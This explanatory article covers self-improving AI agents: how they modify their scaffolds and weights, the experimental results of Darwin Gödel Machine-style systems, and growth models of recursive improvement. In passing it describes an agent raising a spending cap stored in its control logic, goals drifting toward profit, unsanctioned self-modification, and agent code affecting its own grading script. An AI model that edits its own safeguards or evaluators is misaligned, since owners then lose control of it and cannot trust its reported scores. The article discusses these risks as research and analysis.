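# Self-improving AI agents in open economies: self-modification, competition and human oversight

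## What self-improving agents and open agent economies are

A self-improving AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that makes lasting changes to itself and afterwards performs better on some measure. An open agent economy is a market that agents from many owners can enter and whose money and effects flow into the human economy. Either can exist without the other, since an agent can rewrite itself on a researcher's computer without trading, and a trading program can buy and sell for years without changing its own code. An agent that does both could spend its earnings on changing itself, in a market that nobody can see as a whole.

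### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training and then normally leave fixed. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that should influence an answer has to be in the input text. By itself, a model can write an advertisement for a used car but can't post it.

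An agent can do more than produce text because an ordinary program runs around its language model and acts on the output. The program sends the model instructions, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model returns text, which may contain a command to run a script or pay an invoice. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in roughly this way, as a language model plus a traditional program that keeps it running over time and stops it straying from its task. Everything around the model (code, prompts, tools, memory) is usually called the scaffold, or harness.

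*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold, Σ = (p, m, T, g), consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as scheduling or safety constraints. A separate temporary state, X, holds the plans and working notes for the current task and normally disappears when the task ends.

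Self-modification here means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own scaffold, memory, weights or goals. An agent that reads a client's complaint and softens its next reply has altered only X, but if it saves the complaint to a file that it will consult next month, it has altered Σ, and the change will outlast the task.

### Five things an agent can change

Take an invented example, an agent that works as a freelancer. It reads listings for small programming jobs, bids on them, writes the code, delivers it and collects the fee. Its owner gave it some instructions and a small balance to start with. It might change:

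- Its prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model on every call. After losing a run of bids, the agent could replace "charge the normal rate" with "bid just below the lowest offer".
- Its memory. It could note which clients pay late and which software libraries tend to break. Such notes look harmless, but a false one will steer every later job that calls it up.
- Its tools and code. It could write a script that tests each delivery before sending it, or edit the program that runs the whole loop. Since Ren and colleagues count safety constraints as part of the control logic, an agent with permission to edit that logic may also be able to edit a spending cap stored there.
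- Its model weights. It could collect records of its successful jobs and train the model further on them, provided it has the weights or can pay for a training service. Otherwise it could switch to another company's model, which replaces every weight at once.
- Its goals. The owner asked for satisfied clients and a modest profit, and some months later the agent is pursuing profit alone.

Ren and colleagues' notation has no separate symbol for an agent's goal, and it's hard to see where one would go, because the goal is spread across the other components. Part of it is a sentence in the prompt, part is the score that the control logic is set up to raise, and part is the tendencies that training left in the weights. So a goal can shift even if nobody, including the agent, edited anything labelled "goal". Drift is an unintended change in behaviour or goals that builds up over successive self-modifications.

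The same survey describes two ways an agent can change itself. In the indirect route, a separate training procedure updates the model's weights using records, scores or critiques produced by the agent's activity. In the direct route, the agent edits its own scaffold, meaning its prompts, memory, tools or control code. Weight changes tend to be slow, expensive and stable, and they affect everything the model does. Scaffold changes are faster and easier to undo, so an agent with a small budget is more likely to make them, but they can still alter its behaviour a great deal.

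### Change, improvement and acceleration

People often conflate three different claims about such systems. The weakest is that an agent changes itself, which anyone can check by comparing copies of its files from before and after.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on what is measured and on the evaluator, which is the test, score or judge used to decide whether to keep the change. Suppose the freelancing agent's new prompt wins more bids but also brings more refund requests. The agent has then improved at winning bids but become worse at avoiding refund requests.

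The strongest claim about self-improving agents is that each gain speeds up later ones by making the system better at producing them. This is called recursive self-improvement. Suppose an agent tries a hundred rewordings of its prompt, keeps the best, and goes from winning 20 bids in a hundred to winning 30. It might repeat the exercise and reach 33. The agent has improved itself twice, but not recursively, because its search method hasn't changed. Now suppose it rewrites the search method, and the new method finds larger gains than the old one would have found from the same starting point with the same number of trials. That would be evidence of recursion. Rising scores alone are not enough, because they don't show how well the old method would have done. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, makes the same point that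 repeated optimisation doesn't by itself establish recursive improvement. The survey finds limited cases in which systems improved how they produce later updates, but nothing yet that shows reliable acceleration.

Claims of self-improvement vary widely, even among older systems. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues relay Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that much of its success depended on the user, who judged the output and threw out the unproductive rules. Schmidhuber's own 2003 proposal, the Gödel machine, would instead change its code only after proving mathematically that the change raises its expected future reward. Such proofs are very hard to produce for real software, and recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, rely on tests instead.

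### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the interest in recursion goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Irving John Good was a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, and he had already sketched the idea in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The 1965 version fits in a few sentences, and its steps are these:

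1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, but Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

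Evidence that agents change themselves gives modest support to step 2 by showing that machines do some design work. Evidence that the changes are improvements supports step 3 for the tasks the evaluator covers. Step 4 requires acceleration, which Good's text covers very briefly. A machine's ability to design a better one doesn't establish how much better the new machine will be, or how much harder the next round will be.

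In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Steady and halving gains look much the same in the first round or two, but ten successive gains of 10 per cent multiply the starting level by about 2.6, and growth continues from there. If each gain is half the one before, the level never rises more than about 21 per cent above the start.

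Chalmers shows that the argument can start from a weaker assumption than step 1's superiority at everything, so it may still apply to present agents. It requires a capacity G such that increasing G increases the ability to build systems with G at least proportionately. Programming ability is one of his candidates for G. The argument also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises with G. For the freelancing agent, G might be skill at rewriting agents and H might be earning power, but whether the two rise together is an open empirical question.

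Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity it has. These include disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so people could still stop the process even if proportionality holds.

### Open agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it grows unplanned as people adopt the technology. Permeability is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy outside it can affect each other.

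Whether an economy is intentional or emergent doesn't determine how permeable it is. A company could build a closed market with play money to see how its agents behave, which would be intentional and close to impermeable. It could also design a more permeable market that pays in real currency. An emergent economy might turn out partly sealed by accident if agents and humans found it awkward to trade with each other. An emergent and fully permeable economy amounts to agents taking part in the existing human one, and Tomašev and colleagues give reasons for predicting this outcome unless somebody intervenes. They add that permeability is a collective property that no single company or regulator controls, and that a perfectly sealed market would be useless because its value lies in what comes out of it. Their proposals for partial insulation include a separate currency for agents.

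In these terms, an open agent economy is permeable, and its agents have many owners. It may be emergent or designed. The freelancing agent works in one when it takes a stranger's job for real money.

How much an agent can do in an open economy depends on three ordinary pieces of infrastructure. A wallet is software that holds the secret keys for authorising payments. If the agent's program can use the keys, it can pay without a person approving each transaction. Machine payments let one program charge another as part of a request, so an agent could buy a single database lookup or a few minutes of another agent's work. Rented computing is processor time that cloud companies sell by the hour or less. With an account and some money, an agent could start a server and use it to run a tool, train a model, or host a second copy of itself.

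Together these make possible a self-funding agent, whose earnings cover its running costs. An agent, its copies and their modified descendants form a lineage. When some variants survive and multiply more than others, selection occurs, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Oversight and authorisation

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to see what an agent is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. If the freelancing agent's owner reads a complete log every Monday, but the agent rewrites its prompt on Friday night and finishes four hundred jobs over the weekend, the owner sees everything too late to prevent any of it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and they conclude that guardrails must be in place beforehand.

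Unsanctioned self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to itself without authorisation from the person or body responsible for it. The change need not cause harm or involve anything like a motive. If the owner allowed only memory notes, a new testing script is unsanctioned even if every client benefits. A price-cutting rule that ruins the business is sanctioned if the owner let the agent set prices however it chose. Cases are hard to classify when permission is vague. An owner who writes "improve yourself however you can" has arguably authorised the agent to raise its own spending cap, but would probably be dismayed if it did. Responsibility can also be split, as when an owner permits a change that a server company's or model provider's terms forbid.

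### The laboratory and the market

The term "self-improving AI" covers two quite different situations. In one, a company uses its current model to help build the next. In the other, an agent changes itself while it competes for work.

Most of the recent news concerns laboratories. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes the study's finding that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can't check the most important part of the estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive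 Self-Improvement*).

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show who is doing the improving. The Hyperdimensional essay distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a major input to making more and better versions of itself (as when smiths used iron tools to make iron), from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at the laboratories but almost none of strong recursion, because humans still appear to choose the tasks. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, set a stricter standard in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, where he said a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

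The freelancing agent, by contrast, has no research staff and probably no access to its model's weights, so its changes will mostly be easy edits to its scaffold, made while it is dealing with clients. A laboratory can test a new model for weeks before release, and its managers can cancel it. In the market, changes are judged largely by whether clients pay, and the people affected by a bad change may have no authority over the agent and not know that it changed. For these reasons, METR's figure is poor evidence of how agents can change themselves in a market. But an agent that has barely improved its own methods may still be hard to oversee.

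The two settings do affect each other. When a laboratory releases a stronger model, every market agent that can choose its supplier can adopt it the same day. The agent then gets better at its work, and perhaps at rewriting itself, without having discovered any improvement on its own.

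## How agents rewrite their own code and instructions

A program that edits its own code needs a way to decide which edits to keep. The Gödel machine would keep an edit only if it could prove that it is an improvement. The systems people have actually built use test scores instead, which are much easier to get but give a much weaker guarantee.

### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with axioms, which are formal statements it takes as true. These describe the computer it runs on, its initial code, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes, for instance by total future reward. A component called the proof searcher goes through pairs of a program and a proof. If the proof establishes that running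 the program will raise expected utility, the machine runs it, and the program overwrites the old code. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), adds that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher itself.

Proving that the new code beats the old isn't enough, because the searcher might find a better rewrite tomorrow. The machine has to prove an inequality that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates formally. In words, it is:

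expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing the search

The right-hand side includes every alternative the search might find later. A rewrite that brings a small gain but blocks a larger one therefore fails the condition, which is why Schmidhuber could call each rewrite globally optimal. But this optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and it covers only gains that can be proved.

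Hardly any gains can be proved for software built around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that imply how the model will respond to the tool, and nobody can write those down for a function with billions of weights. But anyone can test the tool by giving it to the agent and counting how many tasks the agent solves.

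Unlike the proof, a good score on sixty test tasks doesn't rule out that an edit hurts performance on other tasks, or that the agent should have waited for a better edit.

Gödel Agent was an early system of this kind. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the agent reads its current algorithm, measures how well it performs, has a language model patch the code while the program runs, and then calls itself again. It produces a single sequence of versions, so a bad patch becomes the starting point for the next one.

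### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps old versions and can go back to them. It begins with one deliberately simple coding agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. The archive holds every earlier agent that still works, along with its benchmark score.
2. The DGM draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scorers with few children.
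3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest children go on to a further 140.
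6. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

The diagnosis in step 3 is only partly a self-diagnosis, because a different model from the one that powers the agent decides what to fix, guided by a prompt that people wrote. The prompt also includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while working on it. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand for signs that answers had leaked into the agents' code and found none.

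The odds in step 2 come from a short formula. Let α be the share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Then

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), h = 1 / (1 + n), and the agent's weight is w = s × h.

An agent's chance of being selected as a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are excluded because they have nothing left to fix, and every eligible agent has a nonzero chance. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks has a weight of about 0.05, so the stronger agent is roughly ten times as likely to be selected. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, and the weaker agent is then about half as likely to be selected.

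Useful changes don't always raise an agent's score immediately. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### What the DGM gained and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate of the improvement because the search was guided by results on those 50 tasks.

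The edits are ordinary software engineering. Some let the file editor show a range of lines and replace a single passage. Others made the agent check its output and retry, up to three times, if it had produced an empty change or altered only test files. Later versions made several attempts at a problem and used a model to pick the best. The strongest open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked by April 2025 scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the DGM roughly caught up with the best public agents designed by people at the time.

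The control runs each remove one part of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest version kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best scorer always chosen as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the DGM makes almost no progress. The run in which the starting agent makes all the edits is the most direct test of self-improvement, because its editor never gets better at editing. That run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24, so a fixed editor with a good search procedure produced more than half of the gain on each.

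The remainder is harder to credit to self-improvement, because the runs didn't cost the same. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A run without self-improvement cost about $10,000, as did a run without the archive. Nobody ran the fixed editor on a $22,000 budget. More money might not have helped it much, since Zhang and colleagues report that its gains tapered off quickly. They argue that a more expensive method that keeps improving is better than a cheaper one that stalls. That's reasonable if the DGM does keep improving, but they leave open whether it would do so beyond 80 iterations.

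Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the DGM had used, it solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent, which seems too small a gain to support the general claim of transfer that Zhang and colleagues draw from it.

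### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM can't edit its diagnosis prompt, its rule for choosing parents or its tests. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts systems by whether a change that they keep alters how they make the next improvement. In the DGM it does so only indirectly, because a child that codes better will probably also be better at editing itself, which is a coding task. The same overlap would help the freelancing agent, which sells code, but not an agent that sold poems, since writing better poems wouldn't help it edit its code.

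In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on the overlap. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits programs. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier versions and the number of iterations left, and it may change any of the code, including its own. The method keeps the archive, the human-written tests and, in the main experiments, the human-written rule for choosing parents.

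On coding, the extra freedom gave the hyperagent no measurable advantage over the DGM. Over five runs of 80 iterations, its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The gain was about as large as the DGM's, though the final score was slightly lower. This is still some achievement, because people had tailored the DGM to coding but not the hyperagent.

The other tasks were further from programming. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that tells a learning algorithm how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. These are the median test scores after 100 iterations:

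| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to the tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The scores of zero in paper review exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and random guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The DGM that people had adapted by hand is a better baseline. Hyperagents had a higher median than it did on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that an editable improvement procedure can replace much of the human adaptation, but not whether it can do better.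 The robots' behaviour did differ visibly, as the hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often found ones that only made it stand tall.

A hyperagent that has really become better at improving agents should keep that skill on unfamiliar work. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards and applied them to grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. They froze the meta agent, gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on its starting point. The original, unevolved meta agent and the improvers from the adapted DGM both had a median gain of 0.0, while the evolved hyperagents gained 0.630.

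A further comparison tested the two halves of the program separately. Moving only the evolved meta agent, with a fresh task agent, gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The improvement procedure was therefore the useful half. Its code shows that the hyperagents had built themselves a log of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. One entry records that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, and that a later version should combine its critical reasoning with the balance of generation 64.

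This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn a method of improvement and use it elsewhere. The size of the advantage is less clear. The task agents again started with scores of zero because of their output format, so part of the 0.630 comes from learning to print a grade properly. When the researchers unfroze everything and allowed 200 iterations, earlier experience sped up early progress, but hyperagents that started from scratch nearly caught up, reaching 0.610 against 0.640, a difference that was not significant.

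### Better evidence for each edit: the Mendel Gödel Machine

Other researchers have kept the improvement procedure fixed and worked on its details. The DGM chooses parents by their own scores, which is a weakness because a strong agent may have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead evaluates an agent by the pooled results of its clade (the agent and all its descendants), a measure that Ren and colleagues call clade-level metaproductivity.

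*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that search method but changes the evidence an agent bases an edit on. In the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit starts from the record of one failed task. The Mendel version can also compare one agent's records on two tasks, or the records of two agents from different branches on the same task. Both comparisons use existing records, so they need no extra test runs.

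An agent can narrow down which ability to fix by comparing its failures on different tasks. Suppose a task needs five abilities and the agent lacks one of them. After a single failure, an edit aimed at one of the five at random has a one in five chance of hitting the real fault. If the same fault also makes the agent fail a task that shares only two of those abilities, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model in which an agent is a row of features, each right or wrong. The proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. In their simulations, the advantage disappears when comparisons don't improve the diagnosis, so the case for the method depends on whether they improve it in real agents.

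The real agents used one fixed, fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel version started with the same agent, and each was allowed 200 test runs and 24 edits. On a 60-task portion of SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 68.3 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3 per cent and the Mendel version to 78.3. On a Polyglot portion of the same size, they raised the score from 50.8 per cent to 77.9 and 93.2 respectively. The Mendel version's scaffold also helped on harder coding benchmarks not used in the search. On SWE-bench Pro, it raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3.

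This is a fairer contest than the DGM's, because both methods had equal numbers of tests and edits and used similar numbers of tokens per step. But the samples are small. A five-point difference on 60 tasks is only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. In a control run with the comparison between agents switched off, the Mendel version reached 74.6 per cent on Polyglot, below the 77.9 of the simpler method it extends. Either comparing one agent's tasks does slight harm by itself, or two runs of the same method can easily differ by a few points by chance. The gap between 77.9 and 93.2 is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. The main experiments also lack a plain baseline, such as giving the starting agent the same computing power for extra attempts at each task.

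### An agent for machine-learning research: AIDE²

The company Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a measurable goal, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The outer loop tests each rewrite on three kinds of research task: training models, designing algorithms for optimisation puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. It keeps a rewrite only if its solutions score better than the previous best on data the research agent never sees.

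Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more full runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four benchmarks that had no influence on the search, one of them about weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. Every agent had the same spending limit for each task, so the gain reflects better use of the money. That limit doesn't cover the eight-day search that produced the better agent.

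The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, whereas the original kept refining its current best attempt. It also summarises its history, which made the typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Some of its new code does nothing. For example, the researchers replayed a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with a lucky score and found that it had never changed a choice.

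Any such loop could produce agents that are good at scoring and not much else. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on a task that the search hadn't included, speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They measured how often a speed-up in an isolated test failed to carry over to real use. The failure rate was 55 per cent for the original agent, 32 per cent for the final one and 39 per cent for the engineers' agent. The researchers can't tell which rewrite caused the improvement. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed, which shows that the agent's code could affect the system that graded it.

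The phrase "recursive self-improvement" can mislead here, because in the eight-day run a human-made agent was, in effect, improving other agents. Weco's engineers had built the agent that wrote the rewrites, and it ran on a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.7) than the agents it edited (Gemini 3 Flash). The researchers then put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-made one over three runs each, with average final scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive comparison would cost too much.

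### The price of checking

Testing accounts for most of the cost of these experiments. Running one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. About half of the 80 children could still edit code and so went on to this 60-task test. At that price, testing them would account for roughly $14,000 of the $22,000 total.

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the "RSI tax", the number of tokens that go into improving an agent rather than doing its tasks. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and suppliers charge for them. The researchers gave agents a long series of tasks, scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and counted every token. They tested three methods that check their own changes: Meta-Harness, which edits the agent's control code; EvoSkill, which builds up a library of skills; and RRSI, which edits the scaffold while discouraging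 tricks that suit only one benchmark. With all three, agents used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. Checking accounted for 74.8 per cent of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1 per cent for EvoSkill and 93.6 per cent for RRSI. In one series, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest existing skill sets and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

Much of the spending also brought no benefit. For Meta-Harness, 53 per cent of the tax went on versions that no later task used.

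The researchers compared these methods with a very simple one. After every four tasks, a model reads excerpts from any failures and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent reads before each new task. Nobody tests whether the new note is better than the old one. Across two models and two sets of tasks, this method was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods and used between 65.6 and 71.0 per cent fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that never changed, the share of tasks it solved was 4.7 percentage points higher, and it used 3.6 per cent more tokens.

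This result should temper claims about elaborate self-modification, but it has limits. Accuracy often differs by only a few tasks. The series were also short, with 89 tasks in one case and chains of 15 in the other, which gives a method little time to save as many tokens as it used to find its improvements. In one series, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note-keeper, after using 578 million on its search. If that saving lasted and the searching stopped, the saving would offset the search after about 1,700 tasks, a number that a busy commercial agent might well reach. The comparison also leaves out the DGM, Hyperagents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and AIDE². None of their papers compares the method with a note-keeper, and such a comparison would be useful.

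*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem differently. Its algorithm, ELITE, rewrites the agent's code without using task scores. In each generation, ELITE draws several ideas for edits from the current agent and a compact history of past changes, then applies them to separate copies of the agent in parallel. It discards the copies that fail a pass-or-fail gate and merges the changes in the remaining copies into one edit. The merged agent replaces the current one if it passes a second gate. If no copy survives the first gate, the current agent stays unchanged.

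Skipping the check removes the most resource-intensive step, but leaves only the gates to catch bad changes. An agent could pass both gates and still be worse at its job. The loop would not detect this, so someone has to test the agent afterwards. The note-keeper also skips checking, which makes it the natural comparison for ELITE, and a fair test would give both the same number of tokens.

### Changing the weights

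None of the systems above changes the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that an agent that can write any program could also rewrite a training script and train a new model, but they didn't attempt this because of the computing it would take.

In 1993, before any of these agents existed, Schmidhuber published a design for a network that changes its own weights. A better-known case is self-play, in which a network plays a game against itself and a training procedure adjusts its weights based on the results. A 2017 system reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way, though its learning algorithm remained the one people had designed, as *Hyperagents* points out. Some recent language models learn in a similar way from text they generate themselves.

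In these cases the model supplies the material and a human-written procedure makes the change, much as the DGM's agents write edits while a fixed program determines what happens to them. New weights are harder to check than a new file editor, because an engineer can read changes to the editor's code line by line but can judge altered weights only by their effects. If checking already accounts for most of the cost of scaffold changes, it will probably account for at least as large a share here.

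### What people still supply

The base model probably affects performance more than the agents' own edits do. In 2025, the DGM took 80 rounds of self-modification, two weeks and $22,000 to get from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench. The starting agent in the Mendel experiments, which used a small model from 2026, solved 68.3 per cent before making any edits. The sets of tasks overlap but aren't identical, and the starting scaffolds may differ, but the gap is wide. The agents' edits can still add to the gain from a newer model, as the DGM's did when it moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

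People also picked the benchmarks, wrote the scoring code and decided what counts as a working agent. Hyperagents has gone furthest towards giving agents control over their evaluation, with a preliminary experiment in which they adjust the rule for choosing parents, but its tests stayed fixed. Coding suits these systems partly because such tests exist. Paper review had to be scored against past conference decisions, and much paid work has no comparable set of answers.

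People also set the budget, whether as 80 iterations, 200 test runs or a sum of money for each research task. A hyperagent can use the number of iterations it has left to plan its work, but it has no way to get more.

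## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

The experiments with self-rewriting agents were too short to show whether gains compound. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because a society's existing technology helps its researchers develop new technology. With some changes, their growth models also apply to self-improving software.

### A growth equation for AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of an AI system's software, so that when A doubles, the same computing power does twice the work. Researchers raise A at the rate

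dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and a lower value allows for people duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the team's percentage gains shrink as A rises, because it has already made the easy discoveries.

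Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on its computing power, C, and on how efficiently its software uses that power, so L becomes C × A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = k · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the outcome depends on λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). When λ − β is 0.2, that factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. When it is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

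| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. This is the mathematical form of Good's intelligence explosion. No real system can become infinitely good, so the equation must stop holding before then, though the software could improve enormously first. When λ − β is −0.2, the software still becomes about a thousand times better, but it takes two decades. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that λ − β is at least zero.

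The second doublings in the top and bottom rows differ by less than four months. Anyone watching a real system for two years, with noisy measurements and a growing supply of chips, would have trouble telling which row it matched.

### What weakens the loop

The equation assumes that AI does all the research. In practice, people still choose research directions, and experiments need chips and time. If doubling AI's work multiplies total research effort by only 2^a, where a is AI's share of the effort, the exponent in the growth equation falls from λ − β to aλ − β. With invented values of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the exponent is 0.2 under full automation, so progress accelerates, but −0.2 if AI's share is one half. At these values, AI would need to supply more than three quarters of the effort for the loop to speed up by itself.

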